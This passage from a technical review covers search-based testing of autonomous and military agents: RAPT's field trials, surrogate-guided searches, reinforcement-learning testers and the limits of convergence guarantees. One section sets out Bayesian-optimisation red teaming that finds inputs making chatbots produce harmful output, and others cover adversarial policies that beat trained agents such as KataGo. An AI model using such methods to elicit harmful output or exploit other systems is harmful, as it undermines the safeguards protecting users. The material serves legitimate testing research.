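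Similarly, in the vehicle simulation, RAPT marked more and more of the parameter space as boundary as the navigation drift increased, until it had marked all of it. To address this, the team grouped runs by continuous measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, instead of by pass or fail. The boundaries between these groups hardly moved as the drift grew, even when the vehicle consistently missed its targets.

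Those steadier boundaries mark where the vehicle changes its decision, which may not be where its chance of success changes. A vehicle that always heads for the right place but never reaches it would look stable in these measurements. They help testers separate bad decisions from bad navigation, but testers still need the pass/fail results to know how often the vehicle fails.

### Ten scenarios in the water

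In November 2017 the developers tested RAPT's results at Keyport on a real vehicle, a torpedo-shaped craft about a metre and a half long. Mullins claims that no earlier study had used search-based testing to produce field tests.

The team first reduced the mission's parameters to 13, dropping the small obstacles, which had seldom changed the vehicle's behaviour, and adding the starting battery charge. They generated 150,000 scenarios, of which about 123,000 ran successfully. The simulated vehicle completed its tasks in 93 per cent of them but broke a safety rule in 57 per cent. These are not failure rates for real missions.

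The range allowed 24 runs in the water. The team picked five pairs of scenarios, one for each of five behaviours, and planned to run every scenario twice. They preferred behaviours they thought they could reproduce, and left out some boundaries caused by intermittent software faults because they did not have time to confirm them. That was practical, but it means the live results come from the failures that were easiest to repeat.

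Before the trials, the team simulated 2,000 small random variations of each of the ten scenarios. These runs exposed boundaries that the main search had missed near three of the five pairs. Most of the chosen scenarios were also much closer to a boundary than the main search had indicated. Two pairs had several boundaries close together, so the team prepared spare versions of those pairs with the two scenarios further apart.

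In the water, the actual currents had almost no relationship to the supplied tide data. The vehicle's speed was also wrong, though Mullins describes it as too fast in one passage and too slow in two others. The vehicle behaved as if it had more battery charge and later deadlines than in the simulation.

| Behaviour tested | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| Entering a no-go area near a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
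| Abandoning a waypoint close to a no-go area | Matched, but the rest of the route differed |
| Cutting the surveys short to transmit data | Both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the team used versions with altered time windows |
| Going back to finish the surveys after transmitting | Both fell on the same side until the team lowered one starting charge, and the vehicle then turned back earlier than predicted |
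| Transmitting before finishing the surveys | Matched, but bad weather allowed only one run of the pair |

Mullins counts the trials as a success because every behaviour seen in them had already appeared, either in the main search or among the small variations. That seems fair as a claim about which behaviours exist, but it is weaker evidence of where they begin, since two of the five boundaries differed from those in the simulation.

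The first row of the table matters most for failure search. The simulated vehicle broke a safety rule in a scenario found by the search, and the real vehicle broke the same rule in the same way. But the no-go areas existed only in software, and a simulated sonar detected them because the vehicle did not carry a real one. The trial therefore tested real motion, navigation and currents, but only simulated obstacle sensing.

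### Rare events in AFSIM scenarios

RAPT looks for places where behaviour changes, whereas *AI-driven adaptive analysis for finding emergent behavior in military capability design* (2024; in print April 2026) uses Bayesian machine learning to look for emergent behaviour. The term usually means behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when many parts interact. That definition is too vague for a computer to search with, so the article treats emergent behaviour as rare, extreme events.

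*Accelerated Simulation-Based Analysis of Emergent and Stochastic Behavior in Military Capability Design* (Braafladt, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Georgia Tech, takes a very similar approach with Bayesian optimisation. Its definition adds that the events can be localised, occurring only in a small part of the parameter space, or stochastic, depending on chance. A search for a localised event must reach the right scenario, and a search for a stochastic one must also run that scenario enough times for the event to occur.

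Braafladt compared his searches with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws scenarios at random. He used test problems designed to resemble simulations with many interacting agents. He reports a significant improvement but gives no figure for it in his summary. He then demonstrated the searches on two AFSIM scenarios, using an attack on air defences for localised events and a four-against-four air fight for stochastic ones.

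The test problems are better evidence than the AFSIM scenarios because their author knew where the rare events were. In an AFSIM scenario, a search may find a striking event but miss several others, and nobody can tell how many. But the test problems had the kind of behaviour the method was designed to find, so the improvement may be smaller on a simulator that behaves differently.

Braafladt aimed to help the US Air Force compare new technologies and concepts, so an extreme event could be unexpectedly good or bad. A tester could use the same approach to find failures by searching for extremely low agent scores. The thesis also develops a surrogate that predicts the whole distribution of outcomes for a scenario instead of only the average. This would suit fights that end in either a quick win or a quick death.

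### Missile defence

The US Missile Defense Agency needs charts of how well its defences work across a wide range of scenarios, but dense sampling would take too many simulation runs, according to *Missile Defense Agency*, an undated case study by the software company OptTek. OptTek built a search that uses kriging, another name for Gaussian process prediction, to estimate the score and its variance, then uses both to choose the most informative runs.

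The company says that this produced good maps with "vastly fewer simulation runs" than competing methods. It has a product to sell and does not name those methods or give the number of runs, so its claim is evidence that such searches are in use but only weak evidence of how well they work. Like any search for an accurate map, this one might also spend few runs on failures.

OptTek also describes an extension called difference kriging, which uses the results of earlier studies to speed up similar new ones. The name suggests that it models the difference between old and new results with a surrogate. This could be very useful after a software update, when most of an agent's behaviour is probably unchanged. But a surrogate built on the assumption that changes are small could miss a narrow range of scenarios in which the update made the agent much worse.

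Some military searches can do without a surrogate. Hall, Thengvall and Schauer (2019), in *Simulating a Maritime Anti-Air Warfare Scenario to Optimize a Ship's Defensive System*, tuned a ship's simulated defences with the same kind of optimiser that Ramirez and Thengvall describe. They varied 11 inputs, with more than 55 trillion possible combinations, and ran each chosen combination 30 times. On 15 processor cores, 4,493 combinations took just under seven hours, or about three seconds of processor time per simulated raid. When runs are this quick, a tester can use a simple search even if it wastes many of them. The case for a Gaussian process is much stronger when one engagement takes several minutes.

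In their study, lucky runs can also make a setting look safer than it is. Two of the three searches accept a setting only if the ship survives every raid. Each setting gets 30 runs, so one that protects the ship 95 per cent of the time has a 21 per cent chance of surviving all 30. A search through thousands of settings is likely to accept some of these, so the winning design needs to be tested in fresh runs, as a suspected failure does.

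### How the studies compare

| Study | Agent | Surrogate | Baseline | Failure reproduced live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT, 2017 version (Mullins and colleagues) | Rules | Gaussian process | Latin hypercube, on test functions | No |
| RAPT, later version (Mullins) | Rules | Nearest neighbours | Sobol design, on test functions and the 18-parameter mission | Yes, at Keyport |
| AFSIM searches (Braafladt) | Not stated | Bayesian optimisation | Monte Carlo, on test problems | None reported |
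| Missile defence maps (OptTek) | Not stated | Kriging | Unnamed competing methods | None reported |
| Dogfight tuning (Israelsen and colleagues) | Rules | Gaussian process | Grid of 10,000 runs | No, and the aim was tuning |

None of these studies reports a search for the failures of a trained neural network or a language model in combat. Mullins lists testing adaptive and learning systems as future work. With a rule-based vehicle, an engineer can often trace a boundary back to a rule, such as the one for turning home when fuel is low. A trained agent may have many small failure regions that match no rule, and these would be harder to predict with a surrogate built on the assumption that similar scenarios get similar scores. The search by Moss and colleagues shows that the method can work on learned systems, but the neural network they tested detects runways in single images, a task with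 no opponent.

The live evidence also supports a different method from the one this kind of testing usually relies on. By the time RAPT was tested on the water, its developers favoured nearest neighbours over the Gaussian process and were running more than 100,000 simulations. A tester who can run only 500 engagements can't assume that a Gaussian process would have found the same failures.

A more convincing study would test one trained combat agent with both Bayesian optimisation and random sampling, giving each method the same budget of a few hundred simulated engagements. The tester would rerun every suspected failure with new random seeds and count the distinct kinds of failure each method found. Planting a few known faults in the agent beforehand would also let the tester count those that both methods missed.

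## Many parameters, long sequences and opponents that adapt

Most of the searches described so far adjusted from one to 18 numerical parameters, which the tester set before each run. Many engagements do not fit that form because their outcome may depend on dozens of parameters, on events throughout the fight, or on an opponent that changes its tactics after observing the agent.

### How the search space grows

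Suppose an agent fails only when three scenario parameters each lie within one particular fifth of their range. The failure region then fills 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of the search space. If a region fills a share v of the space, n random runs hit it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. A 95 per cent chance therefore takes this many runs:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − v)

| Parameters that must each lie in one fifth of their range | Share of the space | Random runs needed | Time on one machine at four minutes a run |
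|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 0.8% | 370 | 1 day |
| 5 | 0.03% | 9,400 | 26 days |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 29 million | 220 years |

A tester with 500 runs has a 98 per cent chance of hitting the three-parameter region, but about a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting the ten-parameter one.

These figures depend on how many parameters confine the failure, which may be far fewer than the scenario has. If only three of a scenario's 60 parameters confine the failure, 370 random runs are still enough, but a grid would not benefit in the same way. Random sampling can therefore be a strong baseline even in a very large space.

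### Gaussian processes beyond ten parameters

A search guided by a Gaussian process improves on random sampling when existing runs help to predict the scores of nearby scenarios. With many parameters, few scenarios are near any existing run. For example, suppose there are 500 random runs, each parameter is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the Gaussian process uses a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.2. With two parameters, the closest run to a typical new scenario is about 0.02 away, and the kernel value between them is 0.99. With ten parameters, the closest run is more than 0.5 away, and the kernel value is below 0.05. The Gaussian process then predicts an average score almost everywhere, with almost maximum uncertainty, and the search does little better than random sampling.

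Uncertainty is usually highest at the corners of the parameter space, and a space with ten parameters has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, so a search could use all its runs on extreme combinations. The tester may also have to estimate ten length scales from the same few runs. For these reasons testers usually keep Gaussian processes to about ten parameters, although Frazier's tutorial puts the limit of most successful applications at about 20.

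Methods for searching more parameters each rely on an assumption about the score. *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Sparse Axis-Aligned Subspaces* (Eriksson and Jankowiak, 2021) assumes that most parameters have almost no effect unless the data show otherwise. This often seems reasonable. Israelsen and colleagues, for example, found that only two of their fighter's settings mattered much. But a parameter may matter only in combination with others. If an agent handles large sensor errors well except at short range, a first sample with few short-range fights will make sensor error look irrelevant.

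*High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models* (Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos, 2015) treats the score as a sum of functions that each depend on only a few parameters. A problem with ten parameters might then become five problems with two parameters each. This approach can miss failures that need several conditions at once. Suppose an agent normally scores 0.9, and crosswind, sensor error and a late start each lower its score by 0.05. A model that adds the three effects predicts 0.75 when all of them occur together. If the real score is 0.3, the model cannot represent the failure, even though it is the kind a tester wants to find.

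Local search assumes less about the overall score. In *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019) fit the surrogate inside a small box around the best result so far. They enlarge the box after a series of improvements and shrink it after a series of trials without improvement. The method can search several boxes at once. It works well when scores fall gradually towards a failure, but it may never reach a separate failure elsewhere.

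Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) dispute how much of this machinery is necessary in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*. They let the expected length scales grow with the number of parameters, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation then did well on high-dimensional test problems. Longer length scales let the surrogate draw on distant runs again, which is justified only if the score really varies that slowly. If the score varies faster, the surrogate can again be overconfident, which is a danger in a failure search.

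### Neural surrogates

A neural network can replace the Gaussian process when there are many more runs. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the chance of failure from the test state, a list of numbers describing the situation. They first train it on 500,000 to a million existing results from a different agent doing the same task. They then test the agent of interest and retrain the network after every 5,000 tests.

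With probability ε, the search tests a state drawn at random from the operational distribution. Otherwise it keeps drawing states until it finds one for which the network predicts a chance of failure above a threshold. Yang and colleagues call this Bayesian optimisation, but the rule uses no Gaussian process and no measure of the network's uncertainty, so all the exploration comes from the random draws.

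They tested the method on two small multi-agent games and a simulated two-legged walker, none of which involves combat. In one game, three predators chase a prey around obstacles. In the other, three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. They scored the network by average precision, which is 1 if every failure ranks above every success and roughly equals the failure rate if the ranking is random.

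| Task | Numbers in the test state | Average precision before testing | After 150,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 60 | 0.081 | 0.156 |
| Cooperative navigation | 60 | 0.119 | 0.592 |
| Two-legged walker | 10 | 0.182 | 0.267 |

These are improvements of 93, 397 and 47 per cent. But the 60 numbers are the positions of six objects in five successive frames, and the later frames depend heavily on the earlier ones, so realistic test states vary in far fewer than 60 independent directions. The comparison also doesn't include a Gaussian process, so it doesn't show at what dimension a neural surrogate becomes the better choice.

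In the walker tests without random draws (ε = 0), the share of flagged states that were failures rose from 17 to 30 per cent over the 150,000 tests, but the share of all failures that the network flagged fell from 41 to 4 per cent. The search had become better at finding a shrinking set of failures. When half the tests were drawn at random, the network still flagged 45 per cent of failures at the end.

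Yang and colleagues point out that the random draws guarantee that the search eventually covers every failure. That guarantee assumes unlimited tests. With ε = 0.2, only one test in five is a random draw, so a failure region confined in ten parameters, as in the earlier example, would take about 146 million tests to find if the network never flagged it.

At four minutes a run, even 150,000 tests would take one machine more than a year. To work with fewer tests, the team combined three networks trained on different agents and adjusted only the weight given to each. After 10,000 tests, this gave an average precision of 0.541 on cooperative navigation, compared with 0.213 for retraining one network. But one of the three networks had been trained on the agent under test, and the method mostly had to identify that network, which a tester with a new agent would not have.

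A network can also include uncertainty. *Surrogate Reloaded*, a bachelor's thesis by Montero González (2025), replaced an ordinary neural surrogate with a Bayesian one, which gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. The agent had to park a simulated car, and only about 2 per cent of the training examples were failures. Over 50 experiments, the search with the Bayesian network found 27.8 per cent more failures, and more varied ones. The Bayesian network was not significantly better on two standard measures of how well it separated failures from successes, so those measures may be a poor guide to a surrogate's value in a search. The comparison favoured the Bayesian network, however, because Montero González tuned it over 144 configurations and took the ordinary one ready-trained from an earlier study.

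### Disturbances during the fight

If two wind components and a sensor error change every second of a 300-second dogfight, the search must choose 900 numbers. The tester can reduce that count by defining each disturbance as a curve through a few control points. With ten points per curve, the search chooses 30 numbers, but it can no longer produce a gust that begins and ends between two points.

The choice of curve may also affect whether a search finds anything. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) reports three years of results for a surrogate-based tool in a competition between testing programs. In 2020, using 12 control points and 100-second simulations, the tool found a violation of the requirement for a simulated steam condenser in all 50 trials. In the next two years, with 20 control points and 35-second simulations, it found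 none. Since both settings changed, the results don't show which one mattered.

Adaptive stress testing chooses disturbances step by step instead of fixing the curve in advance. A reinforcement learner can therefore respond to the situation, for example by learning to change the wind whenever the agent starts a turn, while a fixed list of 900 numbers describes only one fight. Tree search instead works on individual sequences, so it needs a simulator that can replay the same events reliably.

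Some systems produce no useful score until the sequence is complete. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, adapts tree search to this case and applies it to software that predicts an aircraft's path in a flight management system. The search builds a complete list of waypoints before running the software, then uses the severity and likelihood of any failure to help choose later lists. Combat testers face the same difficulty if their only score is whether the agent won.

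A tester can also divide the search between two methods. In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei tested a trained agent that adjusts aircraft speeds to keep traffic apart. One search used a Gaussian process to choose speed limits before the simulation. Another used reinforcement learning to control uncooperative aircraft, which could speed up or slow down every 12 seconds. In a combined search, the Gaussian process chose the minimum speed and the number of uncooperative aircraft, and reinforcement learning controlled their moves. The results below are the average number of aircraft, out of 30, that came into conflict with another.

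| What the search controlled | Method | Search | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed | Gaussian process | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum speed | Gaussian process | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Moves of one aircraft | Reinforcement learning | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| Moves of two aircraft | Reinforcement learning | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| Moves of five aircraft | Reinforcement learning | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| Minimum speed, number of uncooperative aircraft and their moves | Both | 7.00 | 4.80 |

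With five uncooperative aircraft, learning made almost no difference, presumably because random speed changes already caused so many conflicts. The combined search found the most conflicts, although it got stuck several times. The rows that involve a Gaussian process give the best value each search found, so luck may have inflated them, whereas Guo and colleagues averaged the other rows over 200 simulations.

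### When learning beats a surrogate

Published advantages of one search method over another often shrink when someone repeats the experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) re-examined a reinforcement-learning method that had apparently found far more driving violations than random testing. They traced the gap to a software setting: the reinforcement-learning runs counted collisions detected by the simulator's sensors, while the random runs used calculated distances that missed many collisions. When both used the sensors, the methods were statistically indistinguishable. On a straight road, for example, reinforcement learning found an average of 6.15 violations in four hours and random testing found 6.20.

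The learner kept a table with one entry for each situation it had encountered. Each situation was described by 19 continuous values, so the learner almost never encountered the same one twice and could not use what it had learned. Giamattei and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, which can generalise between similar situations, and concentrated on collisions with the vehicle in front. The new learner found about twice as many of these collisions as random testing on two of three routes.

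The learner found fewer on the third route. Its reward increased as the two vehicles got closer, so it learned to bring them together in a way that rarely caused a collision. A combat tester who rewards closeness to the agent could likewise get an opponent that flies near the agent but never threatens it. The learner also did no better than random testing for roughly the first 50 minutes of each four-hour search, when it was mostly trying random actions. With slow simulations, the budget might run out before learning begins to help.

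Extra guidance can also fail to improve a search. Fuzzing repeatedly makes small random changes to earlier inputs, and a program called MDPFuzz added a statistical model to steer the search towards unfamiliar behaviour. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the program and tested it on seven tasks. The version without the model did better in most cases. They also found serious errors in the original code. In one task, it saved each simulation's final state instead of its starting state, so some later tests began after the agent had already failed or finished.

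Surrogates have held up somewhat better. Nejati and colleagues repeated a study that used decision trees to identify the parts of the parameter space containing severe failures and confined the search to them. This method found 1.8 times as many distinct failures as the same search without a surrogate in the original study of emergency braking, and 2.7 times as many in the replication, which tested an automated parking system with only three parameters. But two failures counted as distinct if any input differed, so many may have been nearly the same collision. On other measures of the quality of the results, the replication agreed only partly with the original study.

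A search method can also look excellent because the tester has defined failure incorrectly. In their 2020 competition results, the tool broke one requirement for a set of simulated cars in every trial because someone had reversed a subtraction in the formula. After the correction, it never broke the requirement again.

None of these studies compares a Gaussian process with reinforcement learning on the same problem and budget, so any rule for choosing between them is partly judgement. A Gaussian process surrogate is the sensible choice when the tester sets up to about ten parameters before the run and has time for a few hundred runs. Reinforcement learning becomes attractive when failures depend on events that react to the agent and the simulator can complete many thousands of runs. Tree search suits a simulator that replays exactly, but it also needs many runs. At four minutes each, the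 2,000 iterations that Lee and colleagues used for each aircraft encounter would take more than five days. Every comparison should include random sampling and count failures the same way for each method.

### Opponents that learn

A simulated opponent often follows fixed rules with a few adjustable settings, such as how far away it opens fire. Bayesian optimisation can search these settings along with other scenario parameters like the starting range and altitude. The search finds the most damaging opponent within that family of rules.

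A learning opponent can develop tactics outside the family. If θ stands for the settings and π for a complete policy, the two problems are:

adjustable opponent: minimise score(agent, θ) over all settings θ

learning opponent: minimise score(agent, π) over all policies π

Every setting θ gives the opponent a policy, so the agent's lowest score over all opponent policies can't be higher than its lowest over the settings, and it may be far lower. But a policy can have millions of neural-network weights, too many for a Gaussian process to handle. Researchers instead keep the agent fixed and train the opponent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for beating that agent. They call the result an adversarial policy.

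Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated humanoid robots that wrestled or tried to get past one another. The agents had learned by practising against copies of themselves. The new opponents won many games without learning to play well. In one game, the opponent fell to the ground and the agent then lost its balance. An agent that could not see its opponent's position did much better, so the failure came from how the agent reacted to unfamiliar movements.

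The same thing happened to a far stronger agent, the Go program KataGo, which plays better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, although human amateurs could beat that opponent. KataGo misjudged the safety of certain large groups of stones. Human experts learned to exploit the same mistake without a computer's help, and the tactic also worked against other Go programs.

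The obvious defence, retraining the agent against the opponent that beat it, has given only limited protection. Gleave and colleagues found that it protected the robots from the known opponent, but a newly trained one could beat them again. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, but the weakness persisted.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They trained Go programs on hand-built examples of the problem, alternated attack and retraining many times, and tried a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three defences. Most of the reliable new attacks exploited variations of the same basic mistake. The agents had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general principle, even though Go has simple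 rules and complete information.

A tester should therefore train a new opponent after every repair, preferably several from different random starting points, as well as replaying the old failures. This training takes far more simulation than a search over settings. Gleave and colleagues trained their opponents for about 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the agents they were meant to beat. At one decision per second, that is about 67,000 dogfights of 300 seconds, which would take one machine six months at four minutes a fight. One compromise is to train opponents in a faster, simpler simulator and rerun their best tactics in the detailed one.

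These opponents could also practise against an unchanging copy of the agent as often as they liked. An enemy without a copy would have far fewer attempts. Relying on this limit is still risky, because in the Go results people could use the tactic once someone had found it.

### Agents that read text

When an agent uses a language model to interpret orders in ordinary language, the text of the order becomes an input with no obvious scale. A Gaussian process needs a kernel, so the tester has to decide what makes two orders similar. Counting shared words would be a poor measure. "Hold fire" and "Open fire" have opposite meanings despite sharing a word, and "Hold position until fired upon" means nearly the same as "Stay where you are unless attacked", though they have no words in common.

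The simplest approach is to write a template for the order with a few choices, such as its length, the sequence of its instructions and the units for distance. The kernel can then count how many choices two orders have in common. Four features with five options each give only 625 combinations, which a tester can search along with the starting range and sensor error. But the search never tries wording the tester didn't think of.

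Another approach uses a language model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses embeddings to find inputs that cause chatbots and other generative models to produce harmful output. A Gaussian process predicts how harmful the response to each candidate text would be, and the search picks the next text from a prepared pool or makes small edits to one. The search also penalises texts that resemble failures already found. With the same number of queries, it found more failures, and more varied ones, than the other methods tested.

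A Gaussian process normally works poorly in several hundred dimensions. The search is feasible here because it only has to rank a limited set of real sentences, which occupy a tiny part of the embedding space. It still relies on texts with similar embeddings producing similar behaviour. Adding "not" to an order may hardly change the embedding but should reverse the agent's action, so the surrogate could treat a crucial difference as noise.

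A search can also generate new text. *InstructZero* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) runs Bayesian optimisation over a short list of numbers, which one language model turns into a written instruction for another. It searches for instructions that improve performance, but a tester could reverse the objective to search for ones that worsen it. Small changes in the numbers may produce large changes in wording, and some of the instructions may be orders no commander would give. The tester would need to check that each order is clear and lawful before counting a bad response as the agent's failure.

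A combat agent's response to an order is only the start of the engagement, so the tester has to run the simulation to see whether a misread order leads to a lost fight or a broken rule. A language model may also respond differently to the same order each time, so the tester has to sample responses to each order repeatedly. The tester can save runs by first collecting the agent's plans for many orders without simulating the fights, then simulating only the plans that differ from what the order required. This would miss sound plans that the agent carries out badly, so some runs should go to plans that look correct.

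## What a finished search shows about the simulated agent

One lost engagement proves that an agent can fail in the simulator. A search that finds no failure proves much less, because it has run only a few hundred of an unlimited number of scenarios, and the agent may fail in one of the others.

A confirmed failure supports only a narrow claim. Rerunning the scenario with new seeds shows how often the agent loses it, but not how often the scenario would arise in real use or whether the simulator represents it correctly. Developers can still start working on the failure immediately. A tester needs a longer argument to claim that the agent has no serious weakness than to show that it fails in one scenario.

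### From "none found" to "none exists"

Suppose a search of 500 runs finds no score below the pass mark c. To conclude that nothing worse than c exists in the range searched, and that the result matters, the tester has to assume four things:

1. The scenario parameters cover the relevant scenarios.
2. The score records the relevant harm.
3. The surrogate's uncertainty is calibrated, so true scores fall outside its intervals only as often as they should.
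4. The budget was large enough to rule out a score below c everywhere in the range.

A search covers only the parameters that someone thought to vary. If it varies the starting range and the sensor error but keeps the wind at zero, it can't show how the agent fights in wind, however many runs it uses. The best remedy is to rerun some of the scenarios that the agent passed, with random values for the settings that the search held fixed. New failures would reveal that the search left out a relevant parameter. These reruns can't reveal the effect of conditions that the simulator doesn't model.

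The score can also miss harm, for example when an agent wins but hits a friendly aircraft. Testers can use several scores and ask people to watch recordings of randomly chosen passes. If reviewers watch 60 and find no harm that the scores missed, testers can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 5 per cent of passes contain any. This assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they see it.

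Calibration is harder to defend, because a surrogate can be accurate on average and still be wrong where the agent fails. If the agent fails in 1 per cent of the range, 50 random check runs have a 61 per cent chance of missing that region, and the surrogate then passes the check. Gong and Pan (2023), in *A generalized likelihood-weighted optimal sampling algorithm for rare-event probability quantification*, warn that a search may never explore a region that its surrogate wrongly predicts to be ordinary. To address this, they also consider what would happen if the prediction were wrong by a multiple of its uncertainty. This works when the surrogate is uncertain about the region it has mispredicted, but an overconfident surrogate has little uncertainty there.

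Confidence intervals that are each likely to hold for a single scenario may also be unlikely to all hold at once. With κ = 2, the true score at any one scenario has about a 2 per cent chance of being below the lower confidence bound. Across 100 scenarios with unrelated scores, the chance that at least one is below its bound is 90 per cent. The tester can use a larger κ and a shorter length scale, but then needs more runs to rule out failures.

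If the lower confidence bound is still below c for some scenarios when the budget of runs is used up, the search hasn't ruled out failures there, even according to its own model. The tester should report how much of the scenario range this applies to. Planted faults can also help test whether the budget is large enough. If a search of the same size found 19 of 20 planted faults, that would be good evidence that it can find faults of that kind, although real faults may occur in a narrower range of scenarios.

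### The convergence guarantee

A proof that the search converges could replace some of this judgement about calibration and budget. Srinivas and colleagues proved convergence for searches guided by a confidence bound. Adapted to a search for low scores, their result is that the average shortfall over all runs approaches zero as the number of runs grows. A run's shortfall is how far the average score at its setting is above the lowest average score anywhere in the range. The best run's shortfall can't be larger than the average shortfall, so the search eventually tries a setting whose average score is as close to the lowest as the tester likes.

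In the simplest version, the search chooses from a list of N scenarios, and the agent's true scores are a random draw from the same Gaussian process that the surrogate uses. After n runs, with probability at least 1 − δ:

average shortfall ≤ √(8κ²γ / (n ln(1 + 1/r²))), where κ² = 2 ln(Nn²π² / 6δ)

Here r² is the noise variance, and γ is the maximum information gain, a measure of how much n well-chosen runs could reveal about the scores. For smooth kernels, γ grows much more slowly than n, so the limit shrinks as n grows.

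The limit on the average shortfall shrinks slowly, though. Suppose a search has 1,000 possible starting ranges, 500 runs and 95 per cent confidence, and uses standardised scores, a noise variance of 0.025 and a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.2. The formula then requires κ = 6.8 by the last run, whereas testers often use 2. The value of γ is at least 13, because splitting the runs between the middle and the two ends of the range already gives that much. The limit is therefore at least 1.6 standard deviations, so the theorem does not rule out a scenario much worse than any the search has found.

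Real searches usually do better than this limit. In their experiments, Srinivas and colleagues got better results by dividing κ² by five, although their proof no longer applies with that change.

More parameters make the guarantee weaker still. Wang and Zhang (2023), in *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism*, compare the best proven rate for this kind of search with the fastest rate that any method could guarantee. For the Matérn 3/2 kernel, and ignoring slowly growing terms, their formulas give the following increases in the number of runs needed to halve the guaranteed shortfall:

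| Scenario parameters | Best proven for confidence-bound search | Fastest that any method could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as many runs | 6 times |
| 2 | 25 times | 10 times |
| 5 | 400 times | 40 times |
| 10 | 41,000 times | 400 times |

These rates apply to the hardest functions that the assumptions allow. Wang and Zhang's example has a single small peak and many other places where a similar peak could be. Until the search has sampled those places enough, its optimistic predictions for them draw runs away from the real peak. For a tester, the equivalent is an agent that performs equally well everywhere except in one small region of scenarios. Wang and Zhang prove that, with the usual settings, confidence-bound search can't achieve the best possible rate on such problems.

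### A smoothness constant that nobody knows

A particular combat agent's scores are a fixed but unknown function, not a random draw from a Gaussian process. Srinivas and colleagues give a second version of the theorem for this case. It requires an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how sharply the function varies relative to the smoothness encoded in the kernel.

The norm is large for deep, narrow dips. By the scaling in Wang and Zhang's construction, under the Matérn 3/2 kernel, making a dip half as wide without changing its depth multiplies its norm by about 2.8, and making it a tenth as wide multiplies it by about 32. An upper limit on the norm therefore rules out dips that are both deep and narrow, so a finite number of runs can provide information about the scenarios between them.

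Setting this limit for a combat agent is circular, because the tester would have to know how badly the agent could fail within a narrow range of scenarios, which is what the search was supposed to find out. If the score jumps when the agent changes tactics, the norm is infinite under the usual kernels, and no finite limit on it is correct. Randomness in the simulator can smooth out such jumps. For example, if the detection range at which the agent changes tactics varies from run to run, its average score changes gradually, but the tester still has to find out how gradually.

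Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined this problem in methods for tuning real machines. These methods try a new setting only if its lower confidence bound is above a safety limit. A tester who declares an unrun scenario a pass makes the same inference. They give a sharper formula for the multiplier, which for a well-specified noise level no greater than 1 becomes:

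κ = norm + √(ln |I + K/r²| + 2 ln(1/δ))

K is again the table of kernel values between the runs, and I is the identity matrix. If the 500 runs in the example are split between the middle and the two ends, the square root is about 5.7. The multiplier is then 6.7 for a norm of 1 and 25.7 for a norm of 20. The original theorem would give a multiplier of more than 1,700 for any norm, which makes the intervals too wide to use.

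Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of these methods that used a valid multiplier. Most used 2 or another constant, so the guarantee did not apply. In numerical experiments, the true function sometimes fell well outside the resulting intervals. The theory is sound, but it does not support a search with κ = 2.

When the norm is unknown, Srinivas and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and doubling it repeatedly. The guess will eventually be large enough, but a tester with 500 runs can't tell whether it is large enough yet. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that too high a guess makes the search overcautious and too low a guess can make it unsafe.

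Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from the data and give statistical guarantees for the estimate. They used the method to tune trained policies in physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum. This is the most promising reply, but the search can find sharp changes only where it has made runs. Any guarantee about the rest of the range has to assume that it resembles the searched part in some way, which is a bold assumption for a fight between two agents that react to each other.

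In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers can't currently derive a limit on the norm from what they usually know. They propose a limit on the slope instead. Suppose an agent's score can't change by more than 0.1 per kilometre of starting range, and the pass mark is 0.5. A noise-free score of 0.9 then rules out failures within 4 kilometres on either side, so seven such runs could rule out failures across a 50-kilometre span of starting ranges.

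Engineers can at least debate whether the score changes by no more than, say, 0.1 per kilometre. But that limit is false for an agent whose score jumps, and with ten parameters the number of runs grows as quickly as it does for a grid. The method also needs a known limit on the noise. If a single fight can score either 0 or 1, testers would have to average many repeats before they could rule out failures at nearby settings.

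### Two hundred runs

A tester who can't rule out failures may still be able to estimate how often the agent fails, but not from the share of search runs in which it failed.

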